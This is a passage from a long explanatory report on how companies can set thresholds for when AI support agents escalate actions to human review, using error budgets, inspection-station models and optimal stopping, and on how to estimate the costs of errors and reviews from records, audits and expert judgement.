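Escalating everything lets through more dangerous actions than escalating about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody measured. The optimal escalation rate of 64% to 72% also isn't a target for other agents, because 83 of the 125 actions in this set (66%) were dangerous by Turan's labels, so a good policy had to escalate a large share. The refund agent in the first example is wrong on fewer than 3% of cases, and its best escalation rate would almost certainly be much lower.

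## When in a long task should the agent stop and ask?

The break-even rule treats each decision separately, but a support agent may take dozens of steps to handle one request. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step has an independent 99.5% chance of being right, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.995^50, or about 78%.

If a failed task costs $50, each step adds at most 0.005 × $50 = $0.25 to the expected loss. A review costs $5, so an agent that applies the refund threshold at every step never escalates. But the expected loss for the whole task is about $11, and a $5 review of the finished work would prevent all of it if the reviewer caught every mistake. The step-by-step calculation compares the full cost of a review with the expected loss from one step, even though a single review can cover all 50.

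*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many steps an agent can take before its chance of having made no mistakes falls to s. If each step is right with probability p, the number is ln(s)/ln(p). With p = 0.995 and the refund threshold of s = 0.90, that is 21 steps, so a $5 review is worth paying for on any longer task. With p = 0.999, it is 105 steps.

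The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never corrects itself. To test the first assumption, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Error rates rose as the task went on, and rose further when the researchers planted mistakes in earlier answers. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models that reason before answering.

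An agent that corrected a quarter of its own mistakes would finish the 50 steps correctly 83% of the time instead of 78%. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. More accurate models aren't necessarily better at correcting themselves. In one comparison, a model with 66% accuracy corrected 27% of its errors, and one with 94% accuracy corrected only 17%. Those models are old, but a company would still do better to measure how often whole tasks succeed than to estimate it by multiplying the reliability of single steps.

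### Dividing an error budget

Mechanical engineers call a similar problem tolerance stack-up. Suppose ten spacers, each 10 millimetres thick with a tolerance of 0.1, must form a stack of 100 millimetres with a tolerance of 0.5. If every spacer measures 10.08 millimetres, all ten pass inspection, but the stack measures 100.8 millimetres and doesn't fit.

Engineers avoid this by starting with the assembly's tolerance and dividing it among the parts. A worst-case analysis assumes that every part could be off in the same direction, so each spacer gets 0.5/10 = 0.05 millimetres. A statistical analysis assumes that the deviations are independent and partly cancel, so each spacer gets 0.5/√10, or about 0.16 millimetres. The wider tolerance makes the spacers cheaper, but occasionally a stack won't fit.

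An agent's errors rarely cancel out, because a second wrong step doesn't usually repair the first. A company should therefore set error limits for each step that add up to the limit for the whole task, as in the worst-case analysis. If a 50-step task can be allowed to fail 10% of the time, each step can be allowed to fail 0.2% of the time. The task stays within its limit even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

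Splitting the error budget equally across steps is seldom the most efficient choice. Suppose 45 of the 50 steps are routine lookups that fail 0.1% of the time, and the other five need judgement and fail 4% of the time. The total is 4.5% + 20% = 24.5%. With equal shares, the company would need a check that catches 95% of errors on the five difficult steps, to reduce their error rate from 4% to 0.2%. But the lookups use only 4.5 percentage points of the 10% budget, which leaves 5.5 points, or 1.1% for each difficult step. A check that catches three-quarters of the errors on those steps is then enough.

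For an account change, the break-even error probability is only 0.25%, so each step in a 50-step task can have an error rate of at most one in 20,000. Few companies could show that their agent is that reliable. It is more practical to accept some mistakes and catch them before the change takes effect.

### Where factories put inspection stations

A product made in several stages can pick up a defect at any of them. A factory that inspects only at the end wastes work on items that are already defective, but one that inspects after every stage pays for many inspections that find nothing.

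Van Volsem, Dullaert and Van Landeghem (2004), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm and Discrete Event Simulation for Optimizing Inspection Strategies*, add up three costs: testing, rework, and a penalty for each defective product that reaches a customer. They assume rework becomes more expensive at each stage. If a repair costs $2 after stage one and $30 after stage four, finding the defect late costs an extra $28.

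*Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) examines where to inspect and what share of the items to inspect there. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, explains the main result: if costs are linear, the cheapest plan is to inspect either every item or none at each point, much like Deming's all-or-none rule for deliveries.

That still leaves a yes-or-no choice after each stage, and 50 stages allow about a million billion plans. Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming, which breaks a long problem into short ones and reuses their solutions. *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit* (Raviv, 2012) treats the problem as finding the shortest route on a map, where each road is a stretch of production between two inspections and its length is the expected cost of that stretch. A line with 50 stages has only about 1,300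 such stretches, so a computer can find the cheapest plan almost instantly. The method can also allow for defects that later work makes impossible to inspect, such as a fault in a circuit board already inside a laptop.

When inspectors make mistakes, the best policy at each stage usually resembles a single threshold, with one region where the factory should inspect and one where it shouldn't. Eppen and Hurst (1974) found this in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, but also found that it doesn't hold in every case.

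The exact location of a checkpoint often doesn't matter much. In Trippi's calculations, total cost changed fairly little when an inspection station was slightly out of place. Location does matter for an agent's irreversible actions, because a checkpoint even one step too late can't prevent the loss.

*When to Inspect!* (Tang and Tang, 1996) recommends inspecting before costly operations, before operations that cover up defects, and before assembly that is expensive to undo. These rules of thumb carry over well to agents, which might stop and ask before starting a long stretch of work, condensing many records into a summary, or sending a payment.

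### One early and one late checkpoint

Suppose a customer asks the support agent to merge two accounts. The task has three parts:

- The agent identifies the accounts and picks a wrong one in 10% of cases.
- It prepares the merger in 40 steps and makes a mistake in 4% of cases. The preparation costs $80, mostly because the customer can't place orders in the meantime.
- It carries out the merger, which nobody can undo. A wrong merger costs $2,000.

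An early checkpoint, right after the agent identifies the accounts, costs $5. A late checkpoint, just before the merger, costs $20 because the reviewer has more to read. Assume that reviewers catch every mistake and that the agent then gets the work right. If the reviewer finds a wrong account at the late checkpoint, the agent has to repeat the $80 preparation. Mistakes in the preparation cost almost nothing to fix.

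| Checkpoints | Reviews | Repeated work | Wrong mergers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $272 | $272 |
| Early only | $5 | $0 | $80 | $85 |
| Late only | $20 | $8 | $0 | $28 |
| Both | $25 | $0 | $0 | $25 |

The late checkpoint prevents most of the loss because it covers everything that could make the merger wrong. Adding the early checkpoint costs $5 and saves $8 of repeated work, but it would not be worthwhile if the preparation cost less than $50. Reviewing each of the 40 preparation steps separately, at $5 per review, would cost $200.

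The early checkpoint becomes more valuable if the preparation hides the first mistake. Suppose the late reviewer sees a tidy merged account and notices only 90% of wrong mergers. The late checkpoint alone then costs $20 for the review, $7.20 in repeated work and $20 in wrong mergers, or $47.20 in total. Using both checkpoints still costs $25.

An agent that stops for review only before irreversible actions may not need to stop often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need eight reviews, which would cost $40 at $5 each, compared with $5,000 for reviewing every action. A support agent would probably need more, since Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts financial transactions, deleted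 data and sent messages as irreversible.

Software can also handle part of the check before a reviewer sees the case. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. One checkpoint blocks the payment because two employees match the name and the request gives no reason. Once the agent has those details, another checkpoint blocks the payment until the user explicitly approves it.

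Even asking the agent itself whether to stop can help. *SEAM* (2026) replayed agents' booking sessions up to the last click and then asked the agent whether to submit or stop. Harmful bookings fell by 5 to 12 percentage points, while completed harmless bookings fell by less than 3 points. When the fact that made the booking harmful was on the page, harmful bookings fell by 17 to 27 points. A company should therefore put the relevant facts on the same screen as the final decision, which would presumably help human reviewers too.

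### Questions that come too late

An early checkpoint can also be a question to the user. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how fast the answer loses value as the agent works. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the task. The table gives their results on short tasks with software tools. An agent passed a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts. The missing information was either the goal (what the user wanted) or the input (which data to use).

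| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Suppose a failure costs $50 and these pass rates are the chances of success. Learning the goal after 10% of the task is then worth 0.38 × $50 = $19. After 30% it is worth $5, the price of one review, and after 50% it is worth only $2.

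Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to work already done that depends on the missing information. If 60% of the work so far depends on it, they argue, the answer can be worth at most 40% of its initial value. The pattern was less clear elsewhere. On simulated office tasks, the timing of information about the goal made hardly any difference. On software repairs, learning the goal after 90% of the task still raised the pass rate from 46% to 71%. The table's results for goals also come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

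Three models then decided for themselves when to ask, in 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### The value of waiting

Asking early can also waste money, because the agent may be about to find the answer itself. Shaikh treats the choice as an optimal-stopping problem, a type of problem in which someone must decide when to stop gathering evidence and act. At each step, a weaker model can continue or hand the case to a stronger one. Shaikh's symbols are:

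- B_t, the belief in success: the probability, given the evidence up to step t, that the weaker model's finished answer will be right. It plays the role of p.
- κ, the cost of each further step
- γ, the cost of escalating, or c_r
- L, the loss from a wrong final answer, or c_e
- q, the stronger model's accuracy
- T, the number of steps in the whole task

The simple version of the rule compares escalating now with finishing the task alone:

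- Escalating costs γ + (1 − q)L.
- Finishing costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B_t)L.
- Escalating is cheaper when B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The first two terms on the right, q − c_r/c_e, are the threshold for a fallible reviewer. The last term raises the threshold early in the task, when escalating would save the cost of many remaining steps. For a refund that takes 20 steps at $0.10 each, with q = 0.95, the threshold falls from 0.89 at the start to 0.85 at the end.

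This comparison leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.80 and it has one step left, looking up the delivery record. The simple rule escalates now, at an expected cost of $5 + $2.50 = $7.50. Suppose also that the record has a two-thirds chance of raising the belief to 0.95 and a one-third chance of lowering it to 0.50. If the belief rises, the agent acts, with an expected loss of $2.50. If it falls, the agent escalates for $7.50. Including $0.10 for the lookup, waiting to decide costs $4.27 on average.

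The average belief after the lookup is still 0.80. Waiting saves money because the evidence can change the decision.

Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, and proves that this policy has a single threshold at each step. In a simulation with 40 steps, the weaker model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. The loss was 1 for an error, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for each step.

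| Policy | Right answers | Total cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 60.1% | 0.479 |
| Always escalate | 90.1% | 0.249 |
| Simple rule | 93.4% | 0.195 |
| Best constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.153 |
| Optimal thresholds | 96.0% | 0.151 |

The simple rule escalated 62% of cases after one step, because its threshold began at 0.83 and the belief began at 0.60. The optimal threshold stayed below 0.10 until the last step, then jumped to 0.75. A constant threshold, which Shaikh chose by trying many values, did almost as well. The mixed policies beat the stronger model partly because the simulation made that model equally accurate on easy and hard cases.

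Waiting is worthwhile here because each step adds little loss. When Shaikh made the loss per step ten times as large, the optimal threshold was close to 1 for the first half of the task, so the agent should have escalated almost at once. The model also assumes that waiting adds no loss beyond that of the extra steps. A support agent that merges two accounts while it gathers evidence can cause a far larger loss, so it should first collect evidence that is easy to get and decide whether to escalate before it merges them.

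### A test on real models

Shaikh tested the idea on 257 short programming problems with two Qwen2.5-Coder models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved 81%. A statistical model estimated the belief from the smaller model's certainty about each word or symbol it wrote.

Two of Shaikh's three predictions held. The belief became better at separating successes from failures as the answer progressed, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. Escalating partway through was also more efficient than waiting for a complete answer, with the two models together writing 30% less text to reach 75% accuracy. This figure counts both models' text equally, so it doesn't measure the saving in money. Shaikh did not test the third prediction, that the advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse.

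The test used a constant threshold, so it is not evidence for the formula or for the optimal schedule. It did show that q varies. The larger model solved about 96% of the problems that the smaller one got right, but only 56% of those it got wrong. Problems that are hard for the smaller model tend to be hard for the larger one too, so an escalation is worth less than the larger model's average accuracy suggests.

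The theory also assumes that the signals are independent of each other among answers that will turn out right, and among those that will turn out wrong. Real signals overlap. An agent that reads the same delivery date in two emails and counts it as two pieces of evidence becomes overconfident. In a simulation with correlated signals, Shaikh's method had an average loss of 0.158 per case, compared with 0.153 without the correlation. It still beat a fixed cutoff on the raw signal, which had an average loss of 0.166.

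Handing a task to a stronger agent partway through can also help when agents operate a computer through its screen. In one example from *LEASH* (2026), a weaker agent keeps opening, inspecting and closing the same items. A stronger agent takes over at step 8, switches to the keyboard and finishes the task. By default, the stronger agent receives at most six of the weaker agent's recent steps. A short history may help, because earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely.

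### How often Claude Code stops

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks got harder, but the agent stopped on its own more often than users interrupted it, and its stops increased faster.

New users, with about ten sessions behind them, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), and experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

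Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%), and get approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in some of those cases the agent presumably should have asked.

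Claude itself classified the sessions, and most involved software, where people can test results more easily than in customer service. One would expect an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty to ask more questions on harder tasks, as Claude did, but Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study doesn't measure how much each question burdened the user or what loss it prevented, so it can't show whether the agent should ask more or less often.

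## How can the losses be estimated in practice?

The examples so far assumed costs such as $5 for a review, $50 for a wrong refund and $2,000 for a wrong account change. Few companies have such figures ready. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, cites a 2025 survey in which only 31% of respondents felt they fully understood how quality costs affect their organisation's finances.

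A company can work out its thresholds in six steps:

1. Group the agent's actions into classes whose errors have similar consequences.
2. List what can happen after an error in each class, how often it happens and what it costs.
3. Work out the cost of a review.
4. Where records are thin, ask experts or infer the costs from past decisions.
5. Audit a random sample of the actions that nobody reviewed.
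6. Calculate a threshold for each class and set a date for revising it.

### Grouping actions by consequence

The classes should be based on the consequences of an error rather than the tool the agent uses. An agent might use the same tool to correct a misspelt name and to replace the email address on an account, but only a mistake with the email address can let a thief take over the account. Issuing and refusing a refund also belong in separate classes, because wrongly issuing a refund loses money, while wrongly refusing one loses customers.

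If errors are split into too many classes, each class will have too few errors to estimate a cost. A split is worthwhile only if it noticeably changes the threshold. With a $5 review, errors costing $50 and $60 give thresholds of 0.90 and 0.92, so they can share a class. An error costing $500 gives 0.99 and needs its own class. The company can also start with the one or two classes that probably lose the most money. ANSI's *ASQ TR2:2024, Cost of Quality for Better Performance* describes a similar approach for quality costs in general, in which an organisation gradually widens the scope of its accounting.

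### What a wrong action costs

Quality accountants sort costs into four categories, which ASQ illustrates with examples from manufacturing and services. For a support agent, they would look like this:

- Prevention: writing a clear refund policy and testing the agent before release
- Appraisal: reviews and audits
- Internal failure: correcting mistakes that a reviewer catches before they take effect
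- External failure: unrecovered payments, complaints, repeated work and lost customers after a mistake takes effect

Appraisal costs give the review cost, c_r, and external failure costs give the error cost, c_e. Prevention costs belong in neither, since escalating one more case doesn't change them. Internal failure costs are easy to misplace; they reduce the saving from catching an error. If correcting a refund decision that a reviewer rejects costs $4, catching a $50 error saves only $46. The company should use $46 as c_e, which lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89.

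Suppose audits over the past year found that the agent wrongly issued 200 refunds and wrongly refused another 200. The average costs per error are as follows.

| | Wrongly issued | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid out and not recovered | $40 | $0 |
| Staff time and payment fees | $10 | $0 |
| Handling complaints | $0 | $20 |
| Lost customers | $0 | $180 |
| Total | $50 | $200 |

For an agent that manages servers, the largest loss might be from downtime, which the company could estimate by multiplying the minutes of outage by the profit lost per minute.

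Lost customers are the hardest item to estimate, because some would have left anyway. In this example, 21% of the wrongly refused customers left within a year, compared with 6% of similar customers who received their refunds. The mistake therefore caused an extra 15 in every 100 customers to leave. If a customer is worth $1,200 in future profit, the expected loss is 0.15 × $1,200 = $180 per mistake. With only 200 wrongly refused customers, the true difference could plausibly be from 9 to 21 percentage points, so the total cost per mistake could be between about $130 and $270.

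The loss also depends on what the company does after the mistake. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, ran a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The best apology included a coupon for a future trip, and some apologies did worse than sending nothing. If a company normally sends a coupon after a mistake, its error cost should include the coupon and the loss from customers who leave anyway.

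Averages can be misleading when a few errors cause most of the loss. Suppose the company has records of only 12 wrong account changes. Nine were mix-ups that cost $60 each to fix, and three led to thefts costing $2,000, $4,500 and $14,500. The median cost is $60, but the break-even rule uses the mean, which is about $1,800. Without the largest theft, the mean would be only $640. Twelve cases are too few to estimate the mean reliably, so the company needs other evidence.

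### Starting from one known loss

Accounting records leave out many of the costs of poor quality, such as lost sales. In a 1992 article summarised by Orta (2001), Albright and Roth suggested methods for estimating these unrecorded costs, including Taguchi's loss function, which needs only one known loss.

The method suits actions that can be wrong by different amounts, such as the repair quotes in the earlier example. The company picks the size of error it knows most about, probably the one at which customers start to complain. Suppose it finds from its records that a quote $100 too low costs $200 on average: $100 because the company honours the quote, $60 in staff time and $40 in goodwill credit. This gives the same quadratic curve as before, on which a quote $20 too low costs $8 and one $50 too low costs $50.

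As with the televisions, a second known loss can test the curve. If quotes about $50 too low have cost $55 on average, the quadratic curve fits well. If they have cost $100, the loss is closer to linear. Quotes that are too high need a separate known loss, because they lose business instead of forcing the company to honour a low price.

Refund decisions and account changes have no such scale, but the company can start from the loss it knows best and estimate how many times worse another error would be. If managers agree that a wrong account change is about as bad as 40 wrongly issued refunds, its implied cost is 40 × $50 = $2,000. This comparison is rough, but it may be easier to make than estimating a dollar figure directly.

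### What a review costs

A review costs more than the minutes a reviewer spends reading the case. For a refund, the $5 might consist of:

- six minutes to read and decide the case, at $30 an hour: $3
- two minutes to get back to the interrupted work: $1
- the cost of delay, if one waiting customer in ten writes again and each message costs $10 to handle: $1

The hourly rate should include wages, benefits and other employment costs. The company can measure review time from timestamps in the support software, though it should exclude cases left open over lunch. An account change might take 12 minutes because the reviewer phones the customer. It would cost $10, made up of $6 for the reviewer's time, $1 for the interruption and $3 for the delay.

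These figures apply if reviewers have time for every case worth escalating. If they don't, each review also takes time away from another case, so the company should add the shadow price described earlier.

### Prices and thresholds in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used business figures to estimate the costs of a human review and an error in content moderation, where a language model labels posts or videos and can pass doubtful ones to a person. They calculated the cost of a review by multiplying the reviewer's time by an hourly rate. They estimated the cost of an error as the future business a company loses when undetected mistakes drive customers away. A review cost about 64% as much as an error.

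The language model answers each question with one of four digits, which stand for yes, no, not enough evidence, and unclear policy. A second, much simpler model predicts whether that answer is right, using the probabilities the language model assigned to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive options. The company can also send "not enough evidence" cases to a senior reviewer and use "unclear policy" answers to find where its policy needs fixing.

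Bachar and colleagues trained the predictor on cases with known labels. They set aside 20% of the training data, tried thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on it, and chose the one with the lowest cost. They then tested that threshold on new cases from two datasets, one with 1,680 English texts and one with 1,500 short videos in 12 languages.

On the texts, the predictor detected GPT-4o-mini's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single confidence signal. It sent 148 of about 900 cases to review, instead of 331. The reported cost was $38, compared with $132 for the best single signal and $127 for never escalating. The results on videos were less consistent. The cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $37 to $22, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the predictor cost $45, compared with $42 for never escalating. These models are now old, and the method needs retraining for each new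 one.

The reported savings are too large because the cost formula counts caught errors twice. It includes the loss from an error only if the reviewer never sees it, which already leaves out the caught ones, but it then also subtracts the loss that each caught error would have caused. The test set contained 150 errors, so a cost of $127 for never escalating implies about 85 cents per error and 54 cents per review. At that price, the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80, more than twice the reported total.

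The table gives approximate costs on the texts when each error counts once, calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Never escalate | Best single signal | Predictor | Predictor, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $127 | $219 | $123 | $38 |
| GPT-4o | $127 | $175 | $130 | $51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $127 | $210 | $164 | $77 |

The predictor still beats the single signals here, but of the seven models tested on texts, only GPT-4o-mini saves money compared with never escalating, and it saves only $4. The thresholds were probably too high. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, the break-even rule gives a threshold of 0.36, so a case should go to a reviewer only when the label is less than 36% likely to be right. Double counting makes each error look twice as expensive and raises the threshold to 0.68. Bachar and colleagues mostly selected thresholds near 0.5.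 With the corrected formula, the same predictor would escalate fewer cases and could well save more.

A company can catch mistakes like this by checking that its total cost is at least the number of reviews times the price of one review.

### Asking several people for a range

When records are thin, the company can ask people who know the subject, such as staff from its fraud, finance, legal and support teams. Relying on the most senior of them would be risky. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite evidence that in many fields, experience and reputation don't predict who will estimate well. The procedure they tested has five steps:

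- Each person privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then says how confident they are that the range contains the truth.
- An organiser shows everyone how the estimates compare.
- The group discusses the evidence and any different readings of the question.
- Each person privately gives a second estimate.
- The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically, without asking the group to agree.

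Hemming and colleagues had 76 people, divided at random into eight groups, predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of stranded turtles. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. The discussion also helped, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. The cost of an account theft is harder to check than a water temperature, so a company may never find out how accurate its experts' estimates were. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for health-care decisions, describes this procedure and four others in common use.

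Suppose five employees estimate the average cost of a theft after a wrong account change. Their first estimates run from $3,000 to $25,000. When they discuss them, they find that the highest estimate includes a legal settlement and the others don't. Their second estimates are $6,000, $6,500, $7,500, $8,000 and $11,000, which average $7,800. The lowest values they give average $4,000, and the highest average $16,000.

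In the company's records, a quarter of wrong account changes led to theft and the rest cost $60 each. The error cost is therefore 0.25 × $7,800 + 0.75 × $60, or about $2,000, with a range of roughly $1,000 to $4,000. The uncertainty is wider than this range because the one-in-four share comes from only 12 cases.

### Inferring costs from past decisions

Managers who have never put a price on an error may still have revealed one through their decisions. Suppose a manager sends cases to review when the agent is 95% sure, but lets the agent act when it is 98% sure. If the manager is minimising expected loss:

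- At 95%, a review must cost no more than the expected loss from acting, so c_r ≤ 0.05 × c_e and an error costs at least 20 times as much as a review.
- At 98%, acting must cost no more than a review, so 0.02 × c_e ≤ c_r and an error costs at most 50 times as much.

If a review costs $5, the manager is treating an error as if it costs between $100 and $250. If the manager would also review a case at 96% but not one at 97%, the range narrows to about $125 to $167.

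Researchers call this method inverse decision theory. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out how many decisions it needs in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They assume the decision-maker chooses between two options and minimises expected loss. The losses then affect the choice only through one number, the probability at which the decision switches. When the choice is between acting and escalating, that number is the escalation threshold, 1 − c_r/c_e.

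An observer needs about ln(2/δ)/(Dε) decisions to estimate the threshold to within ε with probability 1 − δ, where D is the density of cases near the threshold. If the agent's confidence is spread evenly between 0.90 and 1, D is 10, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate the threshold to within half a percentage point with 95% probability. For a threshold near 0.965, this puts the ratio of the loss from an error to the loss from an escalation between 25 and 33. For a threshold near 0.99, the range is 67 to 200, so the method is much less precise when errors cause very large losses.

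The method depends on difficult cases. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so the decision is no evidence of how someone weighs public health against personal freedom. If the traveller had symptoms and no test, people's decisions would depend on their values. A company should therefore look at its managers' decisions on doubtful refunds, since the obvious ones contain almost no information about the losses.

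The method can work even when people don't use all the available information. Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency room doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two readings alone and find the threshold as before, with the same number of decisions. If the observer has to work out which information the doctor used, halving the error in the estimated threshold takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

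Inferred thresholds can also expose unequal treatment. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating them separately for groups such as patients with and without insurance. A company might find that its managers demand 98% confidence before approving refunds for new customers but only 90% for existing ones. It should then ask whether mistakes with new customers really cost five times as much.

Poor calibration can distort the inferred cost considerably. Suppose the agent is right in only 85% of cases when it states 95% confidence, and in 94% when it states 98%. A manager who has learned this from experience is switching at an actual accuracy between 85% and 94%, which implies that an error costs 7 to 17 times as much as a review. Taking the displayed figures at face value would give 20 to 50 times. The company should therefore recalibrate the agent's confidence before using this method, and ask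 managers how far they trust the displayed numbers.

Managers may also have wrong beliefs. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* describes the same difficulty in research on discrimination, where inaccurate beliefs about a group can look like a preference against it. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) proves that without further assumptions, any pattern of choices can be consistent with accurate beliefs and some set of preferences. After adding assumptions about which facts affect judges' predictions but not their preferences, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would miss their court dates.

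Decisions made out of habit can also make inferred costs misleading. A manager who keeps a cutoff from an old configuration file hasn't weighed any costs, and neither has a user who approves every permission prompt by reflex. Some managers may also care more about avoiding blame than about the company's losses. An inferred cost is therefore best used as a check on the other estimates. If the estimate from the records is $50 and the one inferred from managers' decisions is $200, the managers may know about a loss that the records leave out, or they may be requiring unnecessary reviews.

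### Auditing what nobody reviewed

When one of Rambachan's judges detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. A company has a similar gap in its records, because it learns the right answer when a reviewer decides a case but often not when the agent acts alone. The reviewed cases can't fill the gap, since they are the ones the agent found most doubtful. Unlike a court, the company can go back and check, using the same random audits that recalibration needs. Staff should preferably decide the sampled cases without seeing what the agent did.

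The sample size depends on how common errors are and how precisely the company needs to know their rate. For a true error rate e and a margin of h either side, with 95% confidence, the company needs about e(1 − e) × (1.96/h)² cases. If the agent is wrong on about 10% of refunds near its threshold and the company wants a margin of 3 percentage points, it needs 0.09 × (1.96/0.03)², or 385 cases. At $5 each, the audit costs $1,925, and halving the margin would quadruple that cost.

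The company can audit doubtful cases more heavily, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the agent issued 10,000 refunds by itself, with high confidence in 9,000 and moderate confidence in 1,000. Staff audit 300 from each group and find 3 errors in the first and 21 in the second. The estimated total is 1% of 9,000 plus 7% of 1,000, or 160 errors, an error rate of 1.6%. Dividing the 24 errors by the 600 audited cases would give 4%, which is far too high. Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only 80%, the better estimate is 160/0.8 = 200 errors.

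Rare errors need a different calculation. Suppose an account change costs $10 to review, an error costs $2,000, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Under the rule for reviewers who check proposals, the agent can be wrong in at most one case in 160. (The earlier limit of one in 400 assumed a perfect reviewer and a $5 review.) To be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit, the company can look for a sample with no errors at all:

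- If the error rate is exactly 1/160, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (159/160)^n.
- The company wants this chance to be at most 5%.
- Solving for n gives ln(0.05)/ln(159/160), or 478 cases.

A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 500, it gets through 478 cases without an error only 38% of the time. Allowing one error raises the required sample to about 760 cases and the same agent's chance of passing to 55%.

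A smaller sample may be enough, because the break-even rule needs only the average probability of an error. Baudin uses a formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace to estimate the quality of a supplier's next delivery. If c of the last L deliveries had no defects, the probability that the next one has none is (c + 1)/(L + 2). For account changes, 158 audited cases without an error would give 159/160, which is exactly the required accuracy. The formula assumes that every error rate was equally likely before the audit. A company with good test results could start from a more favourable assumption, and one that has just changed its agent's software should not count audits of the old version.

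### Testing several reviewers on a budget

A company that can choose between several reviewers also needs to know which is most accurate on which cases. It could find out by having every reviewer decide every past case. With the larger model, support staff and fraud specialist from the earlier example, that would cost $0.20 + $5 + $20 = $25.20 a case, or $50,400 for 2,000 cases.

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, developed a method that consults at most one expert per case. It applies to past cases for which the company already knows the right answer, and it works as follows:

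- The system begins with a large set of candidate rules for assigning cases to experts.
- For each case, it picks one expert at random and measures how much the remaining rules disagree about that expert.
- The greater the disagreement, the more likely it is to consult the expert and record whether they were right.
- It gives each result a weight to make up for the cases it skipped. If a result had a one in four chance of being collected, it counts four times.
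- It drops rules that have clearly done worse than the best one, and moves on to the next case.

The method saves money by skipping cases on which all the remaining rules would treat the expert the same way. In tests on ten public datasets, it was about as accurate as a standard method that consulted every expert on every case, but used fewer than 40% as many consultations. The savings grew with the number of experts. On a dataset with 26 experts, consulting one per case takes less than 4% of the consultations needed to ask them all.

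Each simulated expert in these tests was always right about one category and guessed at random on the others, so their strengths were much clearer than those of real staff. The "cost" of an expert was whether they made a mistake, not the price of their time. DeSalvo and colleagues say their results extend to costs that include a fee.

Choosing one of the three reviewers at random for each of the company's 2,000 cases would cost at most $8.40 a case on average, or $16,800 in total. The theory favours choosing reviewers with equal probability, but it doesn't account for the specialist costing 100 times as much as the larger model. A company would probably want to consult the specialist less often and give those results more weight to compensate.

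### From records to thresholds

The table below combines the estimates for three types of action. It assumes that reviewers check the agent's proposals, catch 80% of errors, and never overturn a correct action, so the threshold is 1 − c_r/(0.8 × c_e). The company can measure the catch rate with planted errors, as described earlier.

| | Issue a refund | Refuse a refund | Change an account |
|---|---|---|---|
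| Errors on record | 200 | 200 | 12 |
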